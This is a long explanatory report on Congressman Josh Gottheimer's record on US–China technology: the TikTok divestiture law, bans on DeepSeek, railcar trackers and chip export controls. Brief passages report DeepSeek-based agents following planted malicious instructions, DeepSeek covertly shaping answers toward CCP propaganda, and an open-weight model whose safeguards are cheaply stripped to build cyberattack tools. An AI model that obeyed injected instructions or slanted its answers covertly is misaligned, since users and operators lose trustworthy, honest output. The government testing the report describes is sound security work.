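# Josh Gottheimer on US-China competition in AI and technology

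## Gottheimer's role in Congress and the TikTok law

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, regards China's technology companies as tools of the ruling Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and has backed several bills to limit their reach. He represents New Jersey's 5th district, which includes some of New York's suburbs. A lawyer and former speechwriter for Bill Clinton, he won the seat from a Republican in 2016, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

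His standing in the China debate comes mostly from his seat on the House Intelligence Committee, which oversees the spy agencies. He is the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of its subcommittee on cyber matters and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. The post gives him classified briefings, so he may know things he cannot publish, and outsiders can judge only the public part of his case.

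In December 2025, Gottheimer also became a co-chair of the new House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, alongside Ted Lieu of California and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. The commission is a party body that drafts the Democrats' AI agenda and briefs their members but cannot advance legislation, although Gottheimer's office called it a House commission in *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Route Fifty reported in *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* that it would meet throughout 2026.

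Democrats won the House in November 2026 (Shutt and Figueroa, *Democrats win sizable US House majority amid sweep of close races*, 2026). *Blue wave leaves just 1 New Jersey Republican in the House* (CBS News, 2026) reports that only one Republican in the state kept a seat. Gottheimer's challenger, Sean Kirrane (New Jersey Globe, 2026), was not an incumbent, so the result gives Gottheimer a sixth term. Democrats will chair the committees from January 2027. Ranking members often become chairs, though this is not guaranteed.

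Most of Gottheimer's proposals on China aim to keep Americans' personal data from reaching China, stop the sale of advanced American AI chips there, or prevent Chinese rivals from copying American AI models. He worries that apps such as TikTok could send personal data to China, and he has the same worry about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, whose software he tried to bar from government devices in 2025.

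Much of this record consists of bills. A bill's sponsor introduces it, is responsible for its text and pushes for a hearing. Cosponsors formally add their support, and original cosponsors do so from the first day. Cosponsors aren't bound to vote for the final version, and most bills die in committee. Cosponsorship is therefore good evidence of what a member will publicly support, but poor evidence of how much work he did. Gottheimer's office wrote that he "helped introduce" the TikTok bill, but its lead sponsors were Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, who led the House select committee on the CCP.

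### How the TikTok law works

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act of April 2024 regulates TikTok's ownership and the American companies that deliver the app. It puts no duty on users and does not regulate videos.

Congress named ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, in the text of the law, so TikTok was covered without any finding by the president. The law covers other apps only if the president designates them, and the owner must be controlled by a foreign adversary, meaning China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A company counts as controlled if it is based in one of those countries, if people or firms based there own at least 20 percent of it, or if it takes their direction. The app must also let users share content and have more than a million monthly users. The president must then find a significant threat to national security, after giving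 public notice and reporting to Congress. The Justice Department's *Foreign Adversary Apps* lists websites, desktop and mobile apps, and immersive technology among what the president can designate.

The Congressional Research Service (2024) explained that once the law covers an app, app stores and web hosts may not distribute, maintain or update it. Violators face fines of up to $5,000 for each American user who gets or keeps the app as a result. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so fines could theoretically reach about $850 billion. App stores would be unlikely to take that risk without knowing whether the law would be enforced.

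An app can avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture". The president must determine that the sale would end the adversary's control of the app and rule out any continuing operational relationship, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm (the software that picks the next video) or an agreement to share data. ByteDance had 270 days from enactment, until January 19, 2025, to complete such a sale. *15 U.S.C. Chapter 123* allows one extension of at most 90 days, only if the president certifies to Congress that a path to a sale exists, that the parties have made significant progress and that binding agreements are in place.

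The House passed the first version of the TikTok bill on March 13, 2024, by a vote of 352–65 (Fox Business, *National security concerns linger on Capitol Hill as Americans keep scrolling*). In April, the House attached a revised version to a foreign aid package, which the Senate passed and President Biden signed.

### Gottheimer's two arguments

Gottheimer made two arguments for the bill in his office's release announcing it, *Gottheimer Helps Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Americans From TikTok* (2024). He argued that the data TikTok collects would be "an enormous asset" to the CCP. He also said the Chinese government could use TikTok to "control what an entire generation of Americans see and consume", and that the CCP had shown itself willing to use technology to spread disinformation and "promote antisemitic propaganda".

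Both arguments were at least a year old. At an event in Hackensack in early 2023, he called for the president to have the power to ban TikTok or force its sale. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had just approved such a power, worded so broadly that it worried many Democrats. WPG Talk Radio reported in *NJ Congressman Says President Should Have Power to Ban TikTok* that he and others were drafting a separate bill. He warned at the event that China could undermine the country by "feeding our children communist propaganda", but most of his case that day was about data. According to WRNJ Radio's *Gottheimer announces federal action against Chinese-owned TikTok*, he pointed out that Chinese law obliges ByteDance to assist state intelligence work, that TikTok had confirmed that staff in China could access American data remotely, and that the Federal Trade Commission had fined the company in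 2019 for collecting children's details without parental consent.

After the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, Gottheimer's emphasis shifted to content. That November he and Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the STOP HATE Act, which would require social media companies to report how they handle terrorist material and fine them $5 million for each day they fail to comply. He also asked the Justice Department to make TikTok register as a foreign agent, a status for those who do political work for foreign governments. The Hill, in *Gottheimer calls for US to register TikTok as foreign agent* (2023), quoted him describing the app as China's "propaganda machine". He first used his line about controlling what a generation sees during this campaign, and repeated it in 2024, changing only "kids" to "Americans".

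The public evidence is much stronger for the data argument. Staff in China did have access to the data. In 2022 BuzzFeed News obtained recordings of internal TikTok meetings in which employees discussed that access, and TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, told senators that it existed under security controls. National Review's *Crenshaw, Gottheimer Urge Commerce Department to Block TikTok from Transferring U.S. Data* reports that Chew also said the CCP had never asked for American data and that TikTok would refuse if it did. The article covered a separate effort by Gottheimer, who wrote with the Texas Republican Dan Crenshaw to ask the Commerce Department to put ByteDance on the Entity List, which restricts a foreign company's access to American technology. TikTok replied that the letter misrepresented the facts and the law. The record supports the claim that Beijing could have obtained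 the data, but Gottheimer often went further. For example, he called TikTok "basically bought and paid for by the Chinese government" and alleged that users' information was already going there.

Rep. Josh Gottheimer had less evidence about propaganda. In *Gottheimer, Bacon Introduce Bipartisan STOP HATE Act to Combat Terrorist Propaganda* (2023), his office cited a TikTok video with more than 300,000 views that promoted conspiracy theories about the Hamas attack. It also cited a misleading post on Twitter, an American platform. These examples show that false and hateful material circulated, but they are not evidence that anyone in China promoted it. When TikTok's challenge to the law reached a federal appeals court in 2024, the US government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence of Beijing making TikTok manipulate what Americans saw, and based its case on the risk that Beijing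 might do so.

### The free speech objection

The most awkward dissent for Gottheimer came from Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on his own Intelligence Committee, who voted against the bill in March 2024. In a statement from his office (2024), Himes argued that America's adversaries "shut down newspapers, broadcast stations, and social media platforms" and that the United States does not, because Americans do not trust their government to decide what they may see. He said he had more insight than most into online threats, and he accepted that TikTok posed a problem. But he suspected that some other remedy would be compatible with free expression, and he disliked how quickly the bill had moved, having cleared a single committee less than a week earlier. Because Himes had seen the intelligence, the bill's supporters cannot answer his objection by citing it.

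Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, gave the standard reply on the same day. In the *Leader Jeffries Statement on the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2024), he said that the bill did not ban TikTok but required a sale, which would let users keep the app and make it much harder for a hostile government to exploit their data. He still called the objections "real". Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi were blunter after the vote, saying in a statement from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) that TikTok could not go on operating under its "current ownership structure". This approach has a precedent in American law, which has long limited foreign ownership of broadcast licences.

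The reply is weaker than it sounds because a sale needs a willing seller. If ByteDance or Beijing refuses, the app shuts down in the United States, and the Americans who post on it lose their audience. Gottheimer's own statements weaken the reply further, because someone who objects only to ownership has no need to mention what the videos contain. Gallagher did not mention it in the March 2024 release, but Gottheimer named a kind of speech he wanted Americans to see less of. If reducing that speech was a purpose of the sale, then changing the owner was a way to change the content, which is close to what Himes feared.

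In Gottheimer's defence, when he wrote about controlling what a generation sees, he was objecting to who controls the feed, and that objection would hold even if the feed showed only cooking videos. He also had a separate bill on terrorist content, which applied to American platforms too, and the TikTok law contains nothing about antisemitism or Hamas. An American owner could lawfully show every clip he objected to. These points support the law better than they support his argument for it, because if the clips were the harm, changing the owner would not fix it.

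On January 17, 2025, two days before the deadline, the Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech. They found it content neutral because it depends on who controls the app, not on what anyone posts, so they applied intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than it needs to. The justices accepted the government's interest in keeping China from gathering sensitive data on some 170 million Americans. They reasoned that even if China had not yet used ByteDance for that purpose, the government could reasonably infer that it might.

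TikTok had argued that the government's other interest, keeping a foreign adversary from controlling the feed, was about content and tainted the whole law. The justices did not decide whether it was about content, holding that Congress would have passed the same provisions to address data collection alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad the Court had set the manipulation argument aside, since what one person calls covert manipulation another calls editorial discretion. In *Supreme Court upholds TikTok ban*, Howe quoted the opinion's summary of the national security concerns, which were TikTok's data collection and its relationship with a foreign adversary.

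Gottheimer's remarks about propaganda therefore did not hurt the law in court. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), courts are in any case reluctant to strike down a valid statute because of what individual members of Congress said about it. But the TikTok ruling supported only his data argument. A law that rested on propaganda alone would have faced a much harder legal test, and his statements would have helped its challengers.

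### The extensions and the sale

TikTok briefly cut off its American users around the deadline and came back once Donald Trump, who was about to take office, signalled a reprieve. On January 20, 2025, Trump suspended enforcement for 75 days. He extended the suspension in April, June and September, the last time until December 16, according to the House Republican Policy Committee. The four delays covered 330 days, while the law allows a single 90-day extension. Trump ordered the Justice Department not to penalise companies such as Apple and Google for carrying the app, CBS News reported.

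In June 2025, before the third extension, Gottheimer led a letter to Trump, obtained by Axios (2025), objecting that "multiple extensions" had delayed both TikTok's separation from China and its "much-preferred transfer" to American owners. The signers also asked why the administration had not banned DeepSeek. They acknowledged that American platforms deserve scrutiny too, but said those platforms answer to American law, whereas TikTok and DeepSeek are "opaque" and open to influence from hostile governments. Edwards called the signers bipartisan in *Lawmakers urge President Trump to take action on TikTok, DeepSeek*, but all six were Democrats. The signers again raised concerns about TikTok's content, citing reports that it promoted anti-American and antisemitic material.

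Members of both parties had doubts about the deal. When a tentative agreement with a group including Oracle and the investment firm Silver Lake emerged in September 2025, the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, spoke of "great concern" in Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key Lawmakers Wary of TikTok Deal Trump Administration Preparing* (2025). Sen. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an alternative to the ban, but a November letter from his office (2025) called the extensions unlawful and complained that the public knew little about the terms.

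The sale closed in January 2026, when a joint venture with mostly American investors took over the US business. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the law's 20 percent threshold, and the venture was to retrain ByteDance's recommendation algorithm on American users' data. It is debatable whether this leaves no operational relationship between ByteDance and the US business, but the law lets the president decide, and Trump had already declared the deal a qualified divestiture.

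In April 2026, Gottheimer led a letter with the Republican Elise Stefanik and the Democrat Tom Suozzi to the venture's chief executive, Adam Presser. In the text his office published in *Gottheimer, Stefanik, Suozzi Urge TikTok to Strengthen Age Verification Protections for Minors* (2026), he called the transfer "a meaningful step towards securing Americans' data" and a protection against CCP disinformation and antisemitic propaganda. He did not mention ByteDance's remaining stake or the algorithm, the part of the deal most relevant to his worry about the feed.

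The letter was mainly about children's ages. In 2023 Gottheimer had demanded that TikTok stop collecting personally identifiable information on Americans, beginning with children. Now he urged the company to identify which users were minors from the usage and transaction data it already held. That reversal makes sense if the danger lay in who could access the data, and it is better evidence than any of his speeches that ownership mattered to him in its own right.

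## DeepSeek and other Chinese technology on American systems

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that works through a problem step by step before answering. R1 did about as well as leading American models on many tests, and DeepSeek claimed to have developed its models at a fraction of the cost. The release caused a panic in US markets, according to CyberScoop, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value in one day.

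Washington had its own reasons for alarm. Brown (2025) noted in *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices* that the United States had banned exports to China of the chips thought necessary for the most advanced models, yet DeepSeek seemed to have caught up. Americans were also downloading its free chatbot app in large numbers, and according to its privacy policy, the company kept users' data on servers in China.

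Gottheimer responded to the worry about data with the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act (H.R. 1121), which he announced on February 6, 2025, with Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican who also sits on the Intelligence Committee. He introduced it the next day with 17 original cosponsors, eleven Democrats and six Republicans. Gottheimer was the lead sponsor, which he had not been on the TikTok law, so he bears more responsibility for this bill's text.

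The *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025) would give the White House budget office 60 days to write standards requiring executive agencies to remove DeepSeek from their information technology. The standards would have to include exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security researchers, and agencies using them would have to document how they limited the risk. The bill would not bind Congress, the courts, state governments or private companies, and federal employees could keep the app on their own phones. Gottheimer spoke of an immediate ban, but the bill sets no deadline for agencies to finish removing the app.

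The ban would also cover "any successor application or service" from High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, or from a company High-Flyer owns. Brown took this to mean any AI application that High-Flyer develops, though the word "successor" may make it narrower. The wording of Gottheimer's bill is almost identical to that of the 2022 law that removed TikTok from federal devices, with High-Flyer in place of ByteDance. But unlike TikTok, which is only an app, DeepSeek also gives away the model behind its app.

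### The claim that China was stealing data

Gottheimer said in his office's release, *Gottheimer, LaHood Introduce New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Americans from DeepSeek* (2025), "We've seen China's playbook before with TikTok." He called the DeepSeek app "a five alarm national security fire" and said there was "deeply disturbing evidence" that the CCP was "using DeepSeek to steal the sensitive data of U.S. citizens". In the same release, LaHood focused more on the technology race with the CCP, which he said the United States must not lose. LaHood, not Gottheimer, called DeepSeek a "CCP company".

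The evidence in the release was weaker than the accusation. It was new research showing that DeepSeek's code had "the capability to share user data with China Mobile", a state-owned telecommunications company that US regulators have barred from the American market. The research came from Feroot Security, a Canadian firm. *Congressman sponsoring DeepSeek ban says China has 'tried many, many' times* (Confino, 2025) reports that Feroot found deliberately obscured code in the website's login process, which seemed designed to add American users to China Mobile's online registry.

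Feroot and the outside researchers who checked its work for the Associated Press did not see the code send any data to China Mobile when they tested logins from North America, though they could not rule it out for some users. The hidden code was a good reason for suspicion, and a government security officer would have been right to block the app because of it. But it did not show that anyone had stolen data, let alone that the CCP had.

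Gottheimer's interview with Confino, published the day after the announcement, suggests that he was not relying on secret intelligence. He said he had requested a classified briefing, in which he hoped to learn what data DeepSeek might already have collected, how it was connected to the Chinese government and what it could take from a device. Anyone claiming that the CCP was stealing data through the app would have needed those answers first. He mostly spoke of risk, saying that "the sky's the limit" for potential breaches and that China, "our number one adversary", had often tried to capture Americans' data through software and devices. He presented the bill as a first step while Congress investigated.

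In March 2025, Gottheimer and Rep. Darin LaHood wrote to governors urging them to ban DeepSeek from state devices and networks, as Virginia, Texas and New York had already done. The letter, published by LaHood's office, was more careful about theft than the February release, warning only that the CCP "could use DeepSeek to steal" data. But it made a stronger claim about who was receiving Americans' contracts and financial records. The release said Americans were sharing them with DeepSeek, while the letter said they were "unknowingly sharing" such material with the CCP itself.

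Later findings supported part of the original claim. In April 2025, the House select committee on the CCP concluded in *DeepSeek Unmasked* that DeepSeek "funnels Americans' data" to China through infrastructure connected to a designated Chinese military company, which CTech identified as China Mobile. This conclusion went further than Feroot's. But sending data over a state carrier's network is different from handing it to the party, and almost any service hosted in China has to use such a network because the country's main internet carriers are all state-owned.

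The same month, South Korea's data protection regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts, without their consent, to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. This was a breach of privacy, and it may be the best public evidence that Gottheimer was right to distrust the app. However, he had named a different recipient, and the regulator did not find that the Chinese government had obtained the prompts.

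Gottheimer had a stronger argument available, which he had already used against TikTok. DeepSeek openly stored its users' data in China, where the intelligence law he had cited against ByteDance applies. A federal employee who pasted a sensitive document into the app would therefore create a danger even if the app contained no hidden code. A ban on government devices would also disrupt little work, because employees can use other chatbots. It raises few of the free speech problems that troubled Himes about TikTok, since the government is only deciding what runs on its own equipment.

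### How most of the ban became law without the bill

H.R. 1121 went to the House Oversight Committee on the day Gottheimer introduced it. Congress Docket's bill tracker, *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025), recorded no further action as of June 2026. The bill and a Senate bill with the same terms will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless they pass first.

Congress instead enacted much of the idea through the annual defence act, which contains two bans on DeepSeek. Trump signed the act on December 18, 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Section 1532, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the Pentagon 30 days to require the removal of DeepSeek's AI from its systems, and it bars contractors from using that AI in their work for the department. The ban also covers AI from High-Flyer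 and from any company in which High-Flyer holds at least 20 percent. The defence secretary can waive it case by case for purposes such as research and testing. For other Chinese AI companies, the secretary only had to consider a ban.

The second ban covers the intelligence agencies' national security systems, including those that contractors run for them. Its wording, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, is close to that of H.R. 1121 and sets the same 60-day deadline for writing standards. The House Intelligence Committee handles these agencies' annual legislation, so Gottheimer may well have worked on the ban. The resemblance alone doesn't prove that he did, because anyone could have copied the wording of the TikTok device ban.

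That left the civilian agencies, which the administration dealt with itself. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published an order, dated July 24, for civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them. The order also covers third-party products developed using DeepSeek, and agencies can request exceptions, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Officials issued it under a 2018 law on government supply chain security. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "overstretching" the concept of national security, Chan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*.

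Gottheimer had said that the CCP was stealing data through the DeepSeek app. Twenty months later, a federal council had reviewed the evidence and recommended action. Yet the department's public notice, as Chan described it, still justified removing the app by the location of DeepSeek's servers and by what Chinese authorities could potentially access, rather than by actual data theft.

Together, the defence act and the order now achieve most of what H.R. 1121 was meant to achieve, and in some respects more. The bill would still make the restrictions on civilian agencies permanent, since a future administration could withdraw the order without Congress's approval. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the select committee and was an original cosponsor of H.R. 1121, wants to go much further. In the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), he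 promoted his No Adversarial AI Act, which has not passed. It would ban AI models from all foreign adversaries on federal systems.

### What a device ban cannot reach

DeepSeek's app sends each question to the company's servers, which return the answer. But DeepSeek's main models are also open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters and run the models on their own computers. An American company can therefore host R1 on a server in the United States, as Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a Profound Threat* pointed out. If the server is properly isolated, neither the questions nor the answers go to China.

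Gottheimer's argument about data is a strong case for banning DeepSeek's app but a weak one for banning a copy of the model running in, say, Virginia. His bill reflects this, perhaps by accident. It bans the DeepSeek "application", a word that fits TikTok well but does not clearly cover a downloaded model inside another company's product. The Pentagon ban covers any AI that DeepSeek developed, wherever it runs, and the Homeland Security order covers products built with it. Those broader bans need a further justification because they also apply to software that sends no data to China.

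One justification is that the model itself may be untrustworthy. The select committee found in *DeepSeek Unmasked* that DeepSeek covertly shapes its answers to suit CCP propaganda, and at least some of that behaviour is built into the downloadable model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found security problems in September 2025, when it tested DeepSeek models that it had downloaded and was running itself. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them. No Chinese server was involved, so a ban aimed at data transfers would not have addressed this weakness.

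American companies now use such models on a large scale. On November 20, 2026, the select committee and the House Homeland Security Committee published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese open-weight models. The case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, for customer support. An assistant built on them handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb runs the models on American infrastructure and has not paid a Chinese developer for them.

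The committees found Chinese AI models "already widely used" across the American economy, but could not say how much companies use them in total. Much of that use is hard to track because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from. Chinese models attract companies because they are cheap, customisable and nearly as good as the best. The committees concluded that the United States has no open-weight alternative that can compete on price and performance.

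The committees fear that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models and then face worse terms. This risk, like most of those they named, has little to do with data collection. Some newer licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and in October 2026 Beijing proposed restricting exports of certain advanced models, as Chan reported. The two Republican chairmen compared the situation with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecommunications companies whose equipment American carriers kept buying because it was affordable. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is only partly apt. If China restricted exports, a company could keep running a model it had already downloaded, but it would stop getting improved versions.

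The committees were also worried about hacking. In September 2026, an American AI developer reported that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. It was about as good at this as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Because anyone can download Zhipu's model, users can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The chairmen also pointed to breaches at several large South Korean banks in September and October, where the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is the hardest problem for Gottheimer's approach, because no rule about what Americans may install can stop attackers from getting a model.

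Gottheimer has gone beyond government devices only in letters, and he appears not to have turned the idea into a bill. His June 2025 letter to Trump raised DeepSeek without suggesting that he wanted a ban only for federal employees. Sen. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had proposed barring all imports and exports of AI technology between the United States and China, according to Brown. The administration has been cautious too. The Homeland Security order leaves private businesses and individuals free to use DeepSeek, as The Korea Times noted in *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, but officials held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, Aaj News reported in *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026).

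A ban on private use would be far harder to justify than a ban on government devices. Congress could justify banning the app by citing data collection, as it did successfully with TikTok. To ban downloaded models, officials would first have to find the copies, and they would have to tell companies such as Airbnb to give up a cheap tool that sends nothing to China. The committees' recommendations begin with building an American alternative and finding out which models are running where.

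### Tracking equipment on railcars

Gottheimer has applied the same reasoning to hardware. On April 21, 2026, he and Rep. John Moolenaar introduced the Keeping China Off the Rails Act, which deals with the sensors and tracking systems on freight cars. Current law prohibits tracking technology from foreign adversaries on new railcars but not on existing ones, even those that carry military cargo, according to *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect U.S. National Security on Railways* (2026), from Moolenaar's office. The bill would extend the ban to existing cars in stages, to give the industry time to replace the equipment.

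Gottheimer said in his statement that the CCP, or any foreign adversary, must not be able to "track what we're moving across the country". As with DeepSeek, the argument depends on what Chinese-made technology could reveal, and neither sponsor gave an example of China tracking a shipment. But this time Gottheimer did not claim that China was already doing so, so his statement was better supported by his evidence than the one in February 2025.

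The remedy also works better for railcars than for AI. A tracker has to transmit to be useful, whereas an AI model can run offline, and inspectors can find a device bolted to a freight car. Replacing the devices will cost money, and the cars that most need new equipment may be the ones carrying military cargo. A staged schedule could start with those cars, but it would leave some Chinese equipment in service for longer.

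## AI chips and rented computing power

Bans on apps and railcar trackers keep Chinese technology out of American systems, while export controls keep American technology out of China. AI chips are the technology that matters most in the AI race. Developers train a large model by running calculations in parallel on thousands of these chips, often for months, and they need more chips to run the finished model for users.

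China makes its own AI chips, but they are weaker than American ones. Chris McGuire, a former US official, estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as those of Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and that the gap would widen to seventeen times by 2027. FDD Action, an advocacy group that wants tighter controls, cites this estimate in *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) and adds that Chinese founders name computing power, not money or engineers, as their main constraint.

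A company needs a licence to sell China any chip that exceeds the Commerce Department's technical thresholds. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has repeatedly designed chips to fall just below them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). When the department restricted the A100 and H100 in 2022, Nvidia offered China the A800 and H800, which exchanged data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. DeepSeek used the H800. In 2023 the department began to measure a chip's total processing performance (roughly, its operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles) and its performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below the new thresholds.

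A Chinese AI developer that wants more American computing power than these rules allow can try to buy chips under licence, get smuggled ones, or rent time on chips in someone else's data centre. Gottheimer has cosponsored a bill against smuggling and introduced one about renting, but neither limits licensed sales.

### Buying chips under licence

The Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, but in July it promised Nvidia it would grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the resumption of sales as part of negotiations with Beijing over rare earth minerals, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA's chip sales to China* (2025). In August the Commerce Department approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds.

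The H200 was a much bigger concession. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to China, with the U.S. government taking 25 percent. According to a letter of protest to Lutnick published by Rep. Amo's office (2026), the H200 has six times the processing power of the chips the thresholds then allowed, and China may not be able to make an equivalent chip until 2028.

*Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*, in The Star, describes the conditions in the January 2026 rule. A US laboratory must test the chips, Nvidia may send China no more than half the volume it sells to American customers, and Chinese companies may install them only in China. Trump also put a 25 percent tariff on such chips when they pass through the United States to other countries. The tariff gives the government a share of the sales revenue without charging for the export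 licence itself, which export control law prohibits.

Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, defended the sales by calling the H200 "suboptimal" and noting that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would stay off limits. Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, replied that the administration was using export controls as "a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations". Lutnick had linked the H20 decision to a trade deal, which supports Meeks's complaint.

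Gottheimer does not appear to have made a public statement of his own about either chip. Moolenaar, Meeks and Krishnamoorthi objected to the H20 sales in July 2025, but their objections are not evidence of Gottheimer's view. He had a natural opportunity to address the subject in March 2026, when the heads of the intelligence agencies testified before his committee. His office's account, *Gottheimer Questions Intelligence Leaders at Worldwide Threats Hearing* (2026), gives the most prominence to Iran, economic risks, domestic terrorism and antisemitism.

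His silence on the licensed sales leaves a gap in his record, though it doesn't mean he approved of them. The gap matters because Washington controls licensed sales more directly than any other route, and developers who can buy chips under licence don't need to smuggle them.

### Getting smuggled chips

Smugglers typically buy chips through a company in a country where the sale is legal and then send them to China. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, Nextgov reported in *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026). Trump approved the H200 for sale to China within hours of that announcement.

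A larger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two other men with conspiring to divert servers worth billions of dollars. The men allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* (2026). Liaw pleaded not guilty, and the court set a trial for November, The Next Web (2026) reported.

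Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled into China. The letter that Amo's office published cites a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, which estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he saw no evidence of diversion (Droulers, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*, 2025). By December 2026 he was telling senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

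The Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) is meant to make chip diversion easier to detect. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on May 15, 2025, with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, as co-lead. Gottheimer was one of six other original cosponsors. Huizenga's press release, *Huizenga, Foster, Moolenaar, and Krishnamoorthi Introduce the Chip Security Act*, quotes the four members named in its title but not Gottheimer, so there is little sign that he shaped the bill.

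As introduced, the bill would bar companies from exporting an advanced chip unless the chip could identify its location. Exporters would have to report credible information that a chip had gone somewhere it should not have. The Commerce Department would gain the power to check where chips were and would study further safeguards against misuse.

One way to verify a chip's location is to time a signal. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key so that no other machine can answer in its place. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near. A chip in the Malaysian state of Johor could answer a server in neighbouring Singapore within a few milliseconds. From Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds, and moving a label would not change that.

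The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after the Super Micro charges became public. The vote was 42–0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from Huizenga's office. But the committee's version is looser than the one Gottheimer first backed. Its text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" and lets it choose among options such as location signals and periodic audits at the buyer's site.

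Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, objects that a buyer who knows when auditors are coming can prepare for them. The Super Micro charges make this a serious worry because, if they are true, the men were ready to show an inspector a warehouse full of fake servers. An audit can still work if inspectors arrive unannounced and test the machines, but the version that relies on signals is harder to fool and needs fewer inspectors.

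Even a perfect location check cannot show who is using a chip. A developer in Shenzhen can train a model over the internet on a chip that is in Johor, exactly where the buyer said it would be.

### Renting time on chips

Renting was long the easiest of the three routes, because export controls mostly covered the sale of chips, not their remote use. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have restricted Chinese access to computing power in other countries, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May. Companies in Southeast Asia have since built data centres to serve Chinese clients. Stanciuc reported in *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (2026) that the Singaporean firm Bitdeer is building one in Johor that may serve the Chinese technology company Tencent.

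On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls by letting the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' remote use of American chips. The vote was 369–22, with 39 members not voting, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act*. All the votes against came from Republicans, Chemical Facility Security News noted in *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026), so Gottheimer, a Democrat, either voted for the bill or missed the vote.

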